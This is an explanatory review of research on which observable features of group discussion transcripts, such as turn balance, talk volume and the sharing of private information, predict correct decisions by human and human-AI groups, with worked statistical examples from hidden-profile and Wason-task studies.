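# Which observable features of deliberation transcripts predict correct human-AI group judgments

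## What a transcript marker is and what it is supposed to predict

Psychologists and communication researchers have long studied records of group discussions, such as chat logs and meeting transcripts, to find out why some groups reach good answers and others do not. AI systems now take part in some of these discussions, and someone who was not present may also have to use the transcript to decide how far to trust the group's answer.

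That person, the overseer, might be a manager, an auditor or a safety team at an AI company. Each has an answer and a transcript but not the resources to check the answer properly. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that AI output gets harder to verify as the systems take on harder tasks. Human feedback may stop being reliable altogether once models surpass the people judging them, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). Adding human judgement to every answer also helps little. In the experiments of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgements beat the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. But the AI was wrong and the humans were right on 8.9% of the items, so a perfect way to identify which answers needed a human would have produced a gain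 about twenty times as large.

Transcript markers are one candidate for such a guide, though they are unlikely to be perfect. A marker is a feature that a reader can identify in a transcript without knowing the right answer, such as each member's share of the turns or whether anyone objected before the group agreed. This definition excludes some measures that experimenters use. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, for example, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) counted how many facts about the best job candidate that only one member knew at the start came out in discussion. That count requires knowing which candidate is best and who held which fact, and an overseer, unlike an experimenter, usually knows neither.

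Markers also differ in how much judgement it takes to record them. A program can count turns, but a reader has to decide whether a message expresses agreement with a choice, and readers differ. A marker that two careful readers record differently cannot predict much. Two people who coded the same transcripts for Córdova and colleagues reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.66 on whether a message expressed agreement with a choice and 0.79 on whether it gave specific information. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

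A human-AI group has at least one person and at least one AI system, which takes part in the discussion as a member or as a facilitator. A facilitator steers the discussion without giving an answer of its own. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process interventions, such as keeping time or drawing out a quiet member, from content interventions, such as arguing for an option. Facilitators are supposed to keep to process, but in practice the two can be hard to separate. The AI facilitator that Córdova and colleagues built sometimes played devil's advocate and proposed an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too fast, although it had no access to the candidates' ratings.

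### Questions with a right answer and questions without one

A marker can only predict correctness where there is such a thing as a correct answer. The usual starting point is a distinction that the psychologist Patrick Laughlin drew in 1980 between intellective tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, and judgmental tasks, where success consists in agreeing on something. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, a review of research on group problem solving, set out the four conditions that Laughlin and Ellis later gave for an answer to count as demonstrable:

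- The members agree on the system, mathematical or verbal, for getting to the answer.
- They have enough information to get there.
- At least one of them knows the right answer and is willing and able to show it to the others.
- The others can recognise it when they see it.

Few tasks meet all four conditions, and Levine and Smith prefer to treat demonstrability as a continuum, with algebra near one end and jury verdicts near the other. Two of the conditions depend more on the group's members than on the task, so the same proof may be demonstrable in one group but not in another.

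How groups reach answers depends on where the task falls on the continuum. On an algebra problem, one member with the right solution is normally enough to convince the group, a pattern known as "truth wins". Vocabulary questions and analogies tend to need two such members. In jury-like tasks, the larger faction usually prevails. A lone member who converts all the others is therefore a promising sign in an algebra discussion, but much harder to interpret in a jury room. *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams* criticizes the whole scheme for fitting poorly with standing teams whose members differ in expertise and whose work has many parts. This is a problem because much of the work an overseer would want to check is of this kind.

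Forecasts are a separate category because their answers become known only after the discussion. When a group discusses whether a bill will pass by June, no member can demonstrate the answer, but in July everyone will know it. Researchers can then score the forecast, but one outcome hardly tests a stated probability of 70%, so they need many forecasts before they can call a group accurate. Value questions, such as how much privacy a city should give up for safety, have no agreed answer at any time.

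For demonstrable questions and forecasts, researchers can test whether a marker predicts correct answers by sorting the transcripts by the marker and checking which answers turned out right. Value questions have no answer key to check against. Researchers can still ask whether a discussion of them was fair or well informed, but those are different qualities and need their own measures. Jury verdicts fall in between. Levine and Smith observe that one verdict may well be correct in some absolute sense even though the jurors cannot prove it to each other. Researchers who study juries often can't prove it either, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from puzzles whose answers the experimenters fixed in advance.

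### The Wason card task and the hidden-profile task

Two laboratory tasks supply a large part of that evidence. The first is the Wason card task, a logic puzzle devised by the British psychologist Peter Wason in 1966. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4, the two kinds of card mentioned in the rule. The right answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers.

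*DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2023), a collection of 500 online group discussions of this puzzle, scores answers in two ways. The strict score is 1 for exactly the right two cards and 0 for anything else. The graded score gives 0.25 for each card that a person correctly turns or leaves alone. The popular answer of A and 4 earns 0.50, for turning the A and leaving the K. On the strict score, 11% of participants were right when answering alone and 33% were right after discussion. The average graded score rose less, from 0.59 to 0.72.

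In the Wason task, every member sees the whole problem. A hidden-profile task divides the information among members, so the group can find the best option only if they share facts that each holds alone. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which began this line of research, gives an example in which three people must choose between A and B. Seven facts support A and four support B, all equally convincing. Every member knows all four facts for B, but only one fact for A is known to all three. Each member also holds two more facts for A as private information, meaning facts that nobody else has when the discussion starts. Each member therefore knows three facts for A and four for B, and prefers B. If they voted without sharing their private information, they would unanimously choose B, even though the full set of facts favours A by seven to four.

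In their experiment, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of 18 groups chose the best candidate. When the experimenters divided the same facts among the members in a way that hid that candidate's strengths, 18% of 38 groups did. AI researchers have since adopted the format. *Consilience* (2026) describes HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks that measures how well groups of AI agents pool their information.

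Stasser and Titus say in a footnote that by the "best" option they mean the one supported by most of the group's information, not the correct one. Later experimenters defined "best" more precisely with a counting rule. Córdova and colleagues told participants that the right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Alsobay and colleagues, whose groups chose a host city for a sporting event, added one point for each favourable fact and subtracted one for each unfavourable fact. The best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2, although every member's own briefing put the runner-up ahead. A group that thinks transport matters more than friendly residents may reasonably choose a different city, but its choice will count as wrong.

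Members' beliefs about the task also matter. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) gave students a murder mystery and led some groups to think the evidence was sufficient and others to think it was not. Levine and Smith report that groups spend less time on what everybody already knows when they think the task has a demonstrable answer.

### A correct answer and a useful discussion

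Group members may all be right before anyone speaks. Their answer is then correct and the discussion did nothing for it. Other groups start badly, talk, and end up less wrong. Niculae and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2016), in *Conversational Markers of Constructive Discussions*, wanted to isolate the contribution of the talk, and for this they built an online game, StreetCrowd. Players explore street-level photographs and guess where in the world they are, first alone and then as a team with a single joint guess. The closer the guess to the true place, the higher the score. They compared the team's score with three baselines from the solo round:

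- gain over the mean = group score − average of the members' scores
- gain over the best member = group score − highest member's score
- gain over the worst member = group score − lowest member's score

"Gain from discussion" on its own means the gain over the mean. Suppose three people score 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 on the Wason task, and after discussion the group settles on an answer that scores 0.75 because it is wrong about one card. The members' mean was 0.50, so the gain from discussion is 0.25. The gain over the best member is 0 and the gain over the worst is 0.50. The group did better than its average member, but a supervisor who knew whom to believe could have got the same answer without the discussion.

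Whether a group counts as a success can depend on the baseline. In 1,450 StreetCrowd games, 32% of teams did worse than their members' mean, 36% beat their best member and 17% did worse than their worst member. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) applied similar measures to the 500 Wason discussions. It found that 63.8% of groups ended above their members' initial mean, but only 18.4% beat their best member's starting score and 47.8% fell below it. The scoring explains part of the contrast with StreetCrowd. A Wason group's score is the average of its members' final answers, so it can fall below the best member's score even if that member never changed their answer. A group also can't beat a member who started with full marks.

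The scoring rule matters about as much as the baseline. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, rescored 100 of the same human groups and found that 41.0% improved if only the exact pair of cards counted, and 77.0% if partly right answers earned credit. Markers that "predict improvement" in two different papers may therefore be predicting different outcomes.

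The distinction matters to an overseer because a group can gain from discussion without reaching the correct answer. Tak and colleagues also ran groups made up entirely of AI agents. Groups in which all three agents began with the right answer lost 0.105 on average, since they could not improve. Groups in which all three began with different wrong answers gained 0.177. A predictor of gain would favour the second kind of group, but an overseer who needs a right answer would prefer to start with the first. Gain is the better measure of whether a discussion was worth holding, but an overseer deciding whether to act on the answer needs to know whether it is correct.

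### Correlation, AUC and the question of cause

Studies commonly report the strength of a marker as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if groups with more of the marker tend to do better, negative if they tend to do worse, and 0 if there is no straight-line relation. Moderate correlations are easy to overrate. If half of all groups show a marker and half of all groups get the task right, a correlation of 0.30 means that 65% of groups with the marker succeed, compared with 35% of groups without it. That difference is useful across a thousand transcripts, but it is a weak basis for trusting any single one.

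AUC (area under the curve) suits predictions of a yes-or-no outcome. It is the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Suppose three groups answered correctly and had turn-balance scores (how evenly the members shared the talking) of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, while two groups answered wrongly and had scores of 0.7 and 0.5. The success has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1; the best StreetCrowd model reached 0.60. AUC measures only the ranking, so it doesn't show how many of the answers an overseer flags will be wrong. That also depends on how common wrong answers are and how many answers the overseer flags.

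We can't conclude from either number that the marker produced the success. Able members may both share turns and solve puzzles, in which case ability explains both. Success can also produce the marker. Once somebody has explained why the 7 matters, the others write that they agree, so their agreement results from the group having found the answer.

Experiments that change a marker are a better test, and two such experiments on information sharing got different results. Alsobay and colleagues randomly assigned 281 groups of five to different kinds of facilitation. Groups with an AI facilitator shared an average of 2.9 more facts, out of 30 available, than groups without a facilitator. They chose the best city 23% of the time, compared with 31% for groups without a facilitator, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In an experiment by Córdova and colleagues with 138 groups of three,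 correct unanimous choices rose from 32.6% without an AI to 56.5% with one, whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. Private facts about the best candidate came up 1.7 times per discussion without an AI and 2.3 times when the AI wrote to the whole group, a significant increase. When it wrote privately, they came up 1.9 times, which was not a significant increase. Córdova and colleagues describe the changes in the transcripts as a possible explanation for the improvement, not as causal evidence, which seems right.

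An older result helps explain how a marker can rise while success stays the same. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about a set of job applicants, then had them read the protocol of a discussion in which every fact was shared. Hardly anyone solved the problem. People who already lean towards an option can read all the evidence against it and keep their preference. An overseer who counts the facts in a transcript will not see how the members interpreted them.

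## Turn balance and the amount of talk

Turn balance is among the easiest markers to record. In a well-known 2010 study, psychologists and computer scientists reported that groups whose members shared the talking more evenly did better across many kinds of task. Other researchers have mostly failed to find the same link, partly because of how each team measured balance.

### Measuring how evenly members talk

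The most common measure of turn balance is the standard deviation of turns, which is the square root of the average squared difference between each member's number of turns and the group's average. It is 0 when everyone takes the same number of turns and rises as the turns become less even. Some papers report its square, the variance.

Normalised entropy works with shares instead of counts:

turn balance = −Σ pᵢ logₙ pᵢ

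Here pᵢ is member i's share of the turns and n is the number of members. The score is 1 when all shares are equal and falls toward 0 as one member's share approaches 1.

Suppose three people take 30 turns. If each takes 10, every share is 1/3, the logarithm of 1/3 to base 3 is −1, and the balance is 1.0. If they take 24, 4 and 2 turns, the shares are 0.80, 0.13 and 0.07. The three terms of the sum are 0.162, 0.245 and 0.164, so the balance is about 0.57. The standard deviation of the turn counts is 0 in the first case and 9.9 in the second.

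The standard deviation of raw turn counts mixes unevenness with the amount of talk, but entropy does not. If the second group talks for twice as long in the same proportions, with 48, 8 and 4 turns, its entropy is still 0.57 but its standard deviation doubles to 19.9. Entropy can mislead when a member is silent. Turns of 15, 15 and 0 give 0.63 if n is the number of members, but 1.0, the value for perfectly equal turns, if a program sets n to the number of names in the chat log.

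Measured balance also depends on whether researchers count turns, words or seconds. If three members take 10 turns each, but one writes 40 words per turn and the others write 5, the balance is 1.0 for turns and 0.58 for words.

### The evidence that balance goes with group ability

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups have something like general intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single general factor. Woolley and colleagues put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five and gave them tasks including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. In the first of their two studies, a single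 factor, which they called collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores.

Some groups wore badges that recorded who was speaking. In those groups, the variance in the number of speaking turns each member took correlated with the general factor at −0.41 (p = 0.01, so chance alone would produce a correlation this strong about once in a hundred tries). Groups that a few people dominated tended to have lower scores. The correlation and p-value imply that a few dozen groups wore badges, far fewer than 192. Scores also correlated with the share of women in the group and with members' social sensitivity, measured by a test that asks people to name a mental state from a photograph of someone's eyes. When Woolley and colleagues put all three predictors into one regression, which estimates what each adds to the others, they had similar predictive power, but only social sensitivity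 was statistically significant.

For an overseer, this study's outcome measure is a bigger limitation than the number of badges. It is a general factor, meaning a group's tendency to do well on a mixture of tasks, and some of those tasks, such as brainstorming, have no correct answer. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021, *g versus c*) pooled results from 857 groups and found that the factor correlated at only 0.26 with performance on a separate task. If turn balance were related to performance on a new task only through its 0.41 correlation with the factor, we would expect a correlation of about 0.11 (0.41 × 0.26). If half of all groups were balanced and half succeeded, about 55% of balanced groups would succeed, compared with 45% of the others.

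In a 2014 follow-up, *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, an overlapping team (Engel, Woolley and colleagues) assigned 68 groups of four to work either online or face to face. The 36 online groups used text chat, which is closer to what an overseer has to work with. In those groups, the standard deviation of words per member correlated with collective intelligence at −0.41, the same figure as in 2010. In the 32 face-to-face groups, the correlation, based on speaking time instead of words, was −0.30, which is significant only on a one-sided test.

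Engel and colleagues found that, after controlling for the eyes test and the total amount of communication, the distribution of talk explained a further 2% of the variation in scores online and 5% face to face. Neither increase was significant. Online groups with more perceptive members also had more even discussions, so perceptiveness may explain both the balance and the score. An overseer who only wants a prediction and has no test scores for the members can still use balance as a proxy for this ability, which the transcript doesn't show directly. But the overlap suggests that making members share turns more evenly would not make the group better at the task.

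The largest body of data comes from *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and 5,279 people. Riedl, Kim and colleagues report that "group collaboration process" predicted collective intelligence more strongly than the members' individual skill or the composition of the group. Their summary of the findings doesn't mention turn-taking or break collaboration process down into separate measures. The result therefore supports the general idea that how members work together matters, but it can't count as a replication of the correlation with speaking turns.

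### The tests that found no link

Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, also object that Riedl and colleagues' meta-analysis covers only their own studies, about half of them unpublished, and leaves out other researchers' work, most of which reached different conclusions. In their own test, Rowe, Hattie and Munro gave 85 Australian university students, in groups of two to five (29 groups in all), a set of vocabulary questions, visual puzzles, a brainstorming task and a memory test about a short film. Each student wore a microphone, and a transcription service turned the recordings into text.

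The standard deviation of speaking turns correlated with the groups' total scores at 0.19 (p = 0.33). Less balanced groups did slightly better, the reverse of what Woolley and colleagues found, but a correlation this small could easily be due to chance. Members felt less cohesive in groups with more uneven turns (a correlation of −0.57), so even turn-taking was a better sign of cohesion than of correct answers in these groups.

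Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, studied 105 pairs of students on tasks with a single correct answer: choosing the DVD player that fits a customer's stated preferences, solving arithmetic problems with a tempting wrong answer, and completing visual patterns. Inequality of turn-taking did not predict the pairs' performance (standardised coefficient 0.08, p = 0.24). The members' individual intelligence and confidence predicted it, with coefficients of 0.33 and 0.32.

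A second analysis of the same pairs contradicted the 2010 result more strongly. Blanchard and colleagues sorted the pairs into three profiles, one of them made up of 33 pairs who did much better together than their individual scores suggested. These pairs had less equal turns than the low-scoring pairs, with an average inequality of 99 compared with 58 (p = 0.04). Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the more knowledgeable member may have taken the lead. That is plausible, but their measure doesn't record which member talked most. It is also a standard deviation of raw counts, so the successful pairs might have scored higher just by talking longer.

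For pairs, word counts would be a safer measure of balance than turn counts. If a turn lasts until the other person speaks, two people must alternate, so their turn counts can't differ by more than one. Blanchard and colleagues recorded large gaps in turn counts, so they must have counted one person's successive utterances as separate turns.

### Why the results disagree

Blanchard and colleagues note that Woolley's team has replicated its findings several times, while independent researchers have found no significant relation between turn-taking and collective intelligence. These researchers used different tasks, group sizes and measures, so the conflicting results don't necessarily mean that either side made a mistake.

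Blanchard and colleagues suggest that balance mattered in 2010 and not in 2025 mainly because the tasks were different. Planning a shopping trip together takes coordination, and a group may do it badly if one person decides everything. A visual puzzle mostly takes reasoning ability, which one able member can supply. This explanation doesn't fit all the evidence. Engel and colleagues used many tasks with objectively correct answers, including Sudoku and word unscrambling, and still found that uneven groups scored lower. Rowe and colleagues included brainstorming in their battery and found no such link. Since both teams mainly report a combined score for many tasks, we can't tell from their results whether balance predicts success on the tasks with right answers.

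Statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect, explains some of the disagreement. Rowe and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a correlation of 0.52, which is larger than any reported for turn-taking. The 95% confidence interval around their result, about −0.19 to 0.52, rules out a correlation as strong as −0.41 but not a small advantage for balanced groups. The 2010 estimate is also imprecise, and a true correlation of about −0.15 would be compatible with both results. Low power is a weaker explanation for the result in pairs, since Blanchard and colleagues studied 105 of them.

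Group size may matter too. In a pair, the quieter person hears everything and can object at any point. In a group of five, two people can take over while the other three stop contributing, and the group loses whatever those three know. Of the studies here, the one with groups of four found a link and the one with pairs did not, which fits this account. But Rowe and colleagues, whose groups averaged about three members, also found no link.

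The biggest problem with the measure is that the most skilled member sometimes should talk more than the others. On a task where truth wins, one person has to use extra turns to explain the solution and answer the others' doubts. In a group working on the Wason card task, for example, one member might see why the 7 matters, explain it, give an example and explain it again to someone who missed the point. This group may well have a balance of 0.57, and so may a group in which a confident member argues at length for the 4. Entropy and the standard deviation don't depend on which member took which share of the turns, so both groups get the same score. An overseer who knows the members' track records can check whether a skilled member was dominating the discussion, but those records come from outside the transcript.

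### How much and how fast members talk

The total amount of talk is even easier to count than its distribution, and it predicted collective intelligence better in the groups that Engel and colleagues studied. Collective intelligence correlated at 0.47 with the number of words in online groups and at 0.52 with speaking time in face-to-face groups. Rowe and colleagues, however, found no significant relation between word count and group performance.

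Research on teams more broadly gives reason to doubt that the amount of talk reliably predicts performance. *Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?* (Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis, found that the quality of communication had a significantly stronger relation with team performance than its frequency. Of the eight types of communication measure compared, "information elaboration", which covers contributing and working through task information, had the strongest relation with performance. The two measures of frequency, one based on members' own reports and one on objective counts, had the weakest. The link between communication and performance was also stronger in face-to-face teams than in teams that worked through electronic tools, so a chat log may be a weaker guide to a group's performance than a transcript of face-to-face talk.

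However, many of the quality measures come from questionnaires rather than transcripts. Members rate how clear or open the communication was, and those who know their team is doing well may rate its communication highly for that reason. An overseer would need to identify elaboration in the text itself, which takes far more judgement than counting words.

Evidence from groups that include an AI is limited. *AI-Augmented Co-Design in Healthcare*, a study of six design teams with AI support, reports a correlation of −0.01 between the number of turns and experts' ratings of the teams' work, and one of 0.38 between turn balance and how well the teams thought they had performed. With six teams, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so we can conclude little from either one.

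The most direct claim about pace comes from a study of basketball forecasts. In *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 25 to 30 fans to predict NBA games against the spread, the handicap that bookmakers set to give each side a roughly even chance. The fans discussed each game for about five minutes in chat rooms of four or five people, and an AI agent in each room passed on arguments from the other rooms. Of the 50 forecasts that favoured one side, 31 (62%) were right.

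Rosenberg and colleagues recorded the conversation rate for every forecast in characters per minute per participant. It ranged from 37.9 to 55.6. They describe the rate as positively correlated with accuracy but report no correlation coefficient. Instead, they split the forecasts at the 25th percentile, 43.0 characters per minute. Of the 38 forecasts above it, 26 were right (68.4%), compared with 5 of the 12 below it (41.7%).

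The reported p-value for the faster discussions, 0.017, compares their 68.4% accuracy with the 50% expected from coin tosses, not with the accuracy of the slower discussions. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives p ≈ 0.17 for the comparison between faster and slower discussions, so the difference could well be chance. If two more of the twelve slow forecasts had been right, the slow discussions would have been right 58% of the time. As a predictor of correct forecasts, the split between fast and slow has an AUC of about 0.60. An overseer who rechecked every slow discussion would have caught 7 of the 19 wrong forecasts and also rechecked 5 right ones.

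The study also has a commercial interest behind it, since three of its four authors work for Unanimous AI, which developed the discussion platform. Even if the pattern holds in further data, it needn't mean that faster talk improves forecasts. Fans may have more to say about games they know how to judge.

*Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (Schumann, Bader and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment from the same company, in which groups of four or five baseball fans forecast games with and without an AI agent that searched the internet for relevant facts and posted them in the chat. The groups picked the winner 76.4% of the time with the agent and 60.0% without it (p = 0.050). Each person sent an average of 0.66 messages per minute in both conditions, so counting only people's messages would not have revealed the improvement.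 The agent's posts made up 18% of the messages in its rooms, so a count of all messages would have risen along with accuracy, but it would also have risen if those posts had been useless. On a second task, predicting the total number of runs, the agent made no significant difference to accuracy.

Schumann and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which an AI answered fans' questions about baseball statistics while they chose a fantasy team. People contributed more evenly when the AI was present (p = 0.039), and 85% of participants agreed that its information had strengthened their group's decisions. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not properly test whether the decisions were actually better.

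### When balance is informative

The case for using turn balance is strongest for groups of three or more whose members know different things. If one member of such a group produces 80% of the words, the others have had little room to contribute what they know, and an overseer has a reason to look more closely. The case is weakest for pairs and for puzzles that one person can solve and explain. Turn balance must be interpreted even more carefully when a group includes an AI, which may produce the most words simply because it writes quickly. Researchers have not established how low balance must fall before errors become more common, so any cut-off is a guess until an overseer has tested it on answers of the same kind.

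High balance is much weaker evidence, because a group can take equal turns while saying almost anything. The three people in Stasser and Titus's example, who all know the same four facts in favour of B, could take ten turns each and spend all thirty on those facts. Their balance would be a perfect 1.0, and they would unanimously choose the wrong option. Three people who each chose A and 4 in the Wason task could likewise take equal turns agreeing with one another. In one experiment, accuracy rose while the inequality in members' word counts stayed the same, so a group can also become more accurate without becoming more balanced.

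## Whether members bring out what only they know

Equal turns help little if members use them to discuss facts that everyone already knows. Discussion adds most when members share information that only they have, and the number of these private facts they share is one of the best-supported predictors of a correct group decision. That number is hard for an overseer to measure, because a transcript doesn't normally show who knew what beforehand.

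### Why groups discuss what everyone knows

Psychologists call the tendency to discuss facts that all members know, and to neglect private ones, the shared-information bias. Part of it is arithmetic. A fact enters the discussion if at least one of the people who know it mentions it, so a fact that three people know has three chances and a private fact has one. If every member has the same independent chance p of mentioning each fact they know, then

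chance that a fact comes up = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of members who know it. With p = 0.3, a private fact comes up 30% of the time, and a fact that three members know comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³).

This alone can hide the right answer in the example from Stasser and Titus, where seven facts favour A and four favour B. All three members know the four facts for B, so about 2.6 of them come up on average (4 × 0.66). A has one shared fact and six private ones, so about 2.5 come up (0.66 + 6 × 0.30). A's lead has disappeared, although nobody argued for B or held anything back. The gap between shared and private facts also widens with group size. In a group of five, a shared fact would come up 83% of the time and a private one still 30%. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that larger groups typically spend a greater proportion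 of their discussion on shared information.

Members' early preferences then affect which facts they mention. Stasser and Titus argue that members more easily recall facts that fit their current preference and feel expected to argue for it. In the example, all three members start out preferring B. If each member mentions each fact they know for B with probability 0.4 and each fact they know for A with probability 0.2, the discussion now brings out, on average, about 3.1 facts for B and 1.7 for A.

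Other members' reactions also discourage people from sharing what only they know. Members can check a shared fact against their own knowledge, but have to take a private fact on one person's word. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests that members also rate each other as more capable when they mention shared information. Experts, leaders and others with high status have less need to impress, and they bring up more private information.

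In Stasser and Titus's experiment, discussion made the initial error more common. Where every member's information favoured the same weaker candidate, 61% of members preferred him before the discussion and 75% afterwards, while support for the best candidate fell from 25% to 20%. Seven of the 38 groups with divided information chose the best candidate, but in all seven at least two of the four members had preferred him from the start. An overseer who saw only those seven correct answers might have concluded that the groups had pooled their information well, when they may have just followed their initial preferences.

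Whether members discuss facts or preferences first also matters. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) in which some face-to-face groups exchanged facts before preferences and others did the reverse. The groups that started with facts found the best option 40% of the time, compared with 7% for those that started with preferences. An overseer can see this order in a transcript without knowing who held which fact.

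### How researchers count information sharing

Researchers use several markers of information sharing, which can give different pictures of the same discussion:

- Coverage is the number of different private facts that come up at least once.
- Focus is the share of all mentions of facts that concern private facts.
- Repetition is the number of times members mention a fact again after its first mention.
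- Specificity is the share of contributions that state a concrete fact, such as a candidate's rating for publications, instead of a general claim that the candidate has many strengths.

Suppose one group mentions six private facts and six shared facts, once each, and another mentions two private facts and one shared fact. The second group has the higher focus (67% compared with 50%), but the first has three times the coverage and is much better informed.

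Coverage seems to predict correct decisions better than focus does. Nicholson and colleagues report that Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), who pooled 65 hidden-profile studies, found that decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with coverage and 0.25 with focus. If half of all groups had high coverage and half decided correctly, a correlation of 0.56 would mean that 78% of the high-coverage groups were right, compared with 22% of the others. *Process gains in group decision making* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2011) similarly argues that groups fail to solve hidden profiles because they pool too little information overall, rather than because they favour shared facts. An overseer should therefore worry more about a discussion that covers little of the available information than about one that covers a lot but repeats common knowledge.

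Repetition is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on which facts members repeat. Nicholson and colleagues cite a study by Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek (2003) in which a switch from a worse option to a better one was less likely when members repeated shared information. Repeating private information may have the opposite effect. In *The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Enhances Information Sharing and Group Decision Making Quality*, De Wilde, Ten Velden and De Dreu (2017) gave 38 groups of three a murder mystery to solve by text chat. Members of half the groups first took a nasal spray containing oxytocin, a hormone that affects social behaviour, and the rest took a placebo. The oxytocin groups repeated private arguments more often than the placebo groups did, but repeated shared ones about as often. Private arguments made up 49% of the discussion in the oxytocin groups and 34% in the placebo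 groups.

The oxytocin groups named the right suspect 74% of the time and the placebo groups 47%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.097). De Wilde and colleagues also found that a greater focus on private information predicted correct decisions, which is more direct evidence for the marker. However, the estimate of oxytocin's effect on decisions through this focus is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 5.61 that barely excludes zero.

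An overseer cannot tell whether a group's focus is low without knowing how much of the information was private to begin with. In this study, 9 of the 24 arguments in the case materials (37.5%) were private, and the placebo groups' focus was not significantly below that figure. An overseer who didn't know this could mistake a discussion in which 34% of the arguments are private for one heavily biased towards shared information.

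### The evidence from 72 studies

The broadest evidence comes from *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009), a meta-analysis of 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Information sharing correlated at 0.42 with team performance. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch then separated two things that researchers had both called information sharing. "Uniqueness" means bringing out facts that other members lack, while "openness" means discussing the task broadly and keeping one another informed, regardless of who knew what at the start. Some studies measured openness from recordings, and others used questionnaires that asked members how freely the team shared information.

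Uniqueness had a correlation of 0.50 with performance, and openness had one of 0.32. Openness was more strongly linked to cohesion (0.31 against 0.11), so a team that talks freely may get along better without deciding much better. The performance gap is less certain for decision quality, the outcome an overseer cares about. On that measure, which includes whether decisions were correct, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found correlations of 0.47 for uniqueness and 0.35 for openness, with overlapping confidence intervals.

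These figures probably overstate how well an overseer could predict correct answers from a transcript. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch corrected them upwards to allow for unreliable measurement, but an overseer has to work with the unreliable measures. The uncorrected correlation for uniqueness was 0.44. The database also mixes counts from discussions with experimental comparisons. For 47 of the 72 studies, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch calculated correlations from other statistics, such as the difference between an experimental and a control group. In some of those experiments, researchers varied how much private information members received but did not measure how much they shared.

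The correlation between information sharing and performance also varied by type of task. It was 0.53 for hidden-profile tasks with a demonstrable answer and 0.36 or 0.37 for the other three types, though the confidence intervals overlapped. We would expect a stronger correlation in hidden-profile tasks because experimenters design them so that private facts decide the answer. In ordinary work, a private fact may be irrelevant or wrong.

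Two further results make sharing harder to use as a sign of quality. Groups shared more when more of their members could have reached the right answer alone (a correlation of 0.52, from only four studies), so some groups that share a lot may be right because their members were already well informed. Groups also shared more when their members were similar (a correlation of 0.22), so the groups with the most to gain from pooling different knowledge tended to share less.

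### What AI facilitators changed

Several experiments have tried using an AI to draw out information that only one member holds. The clearest success was in the study by Córdova and colleagues, in which groups of three chose among three candidates for a faculty job. Each candidate had ten attributes, rated average, good or exceptional. Everyone could see four of them, and each member also saw two that the others could not. The best candidate, A, had four exceptional ratings, and the other two had three each. Before the discussion, one member's information favoured A, another's favoured B and the third's favoured C. This made the task easier than the classic hidden profile, where every member starts out favouring a wrong choice.

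In two of the three conditions, GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, read the chat and rated how helpful three kinds of message would be: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or an argument for an alternative. If the highest rating exceeded 70 out of 100, it wrote that message to the whole group or privately to one member, depending on the condition. It was not given the candidates' ratings and had only what members revealed in the chat. In the whole-group version, its instructions listed which attributes each member had information about, so it could direct questions about teaching or funding to the right member.

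Unanimous correct decisions rose from 15 of 46 groups without an AI to 26 of 46 with each version. But only the whole-group version significantly increased the number of private facts about A that came out. For a given number of messages and of different facts discussed, groups with private facilitation repeated public facts about half as often as groups without an AI.

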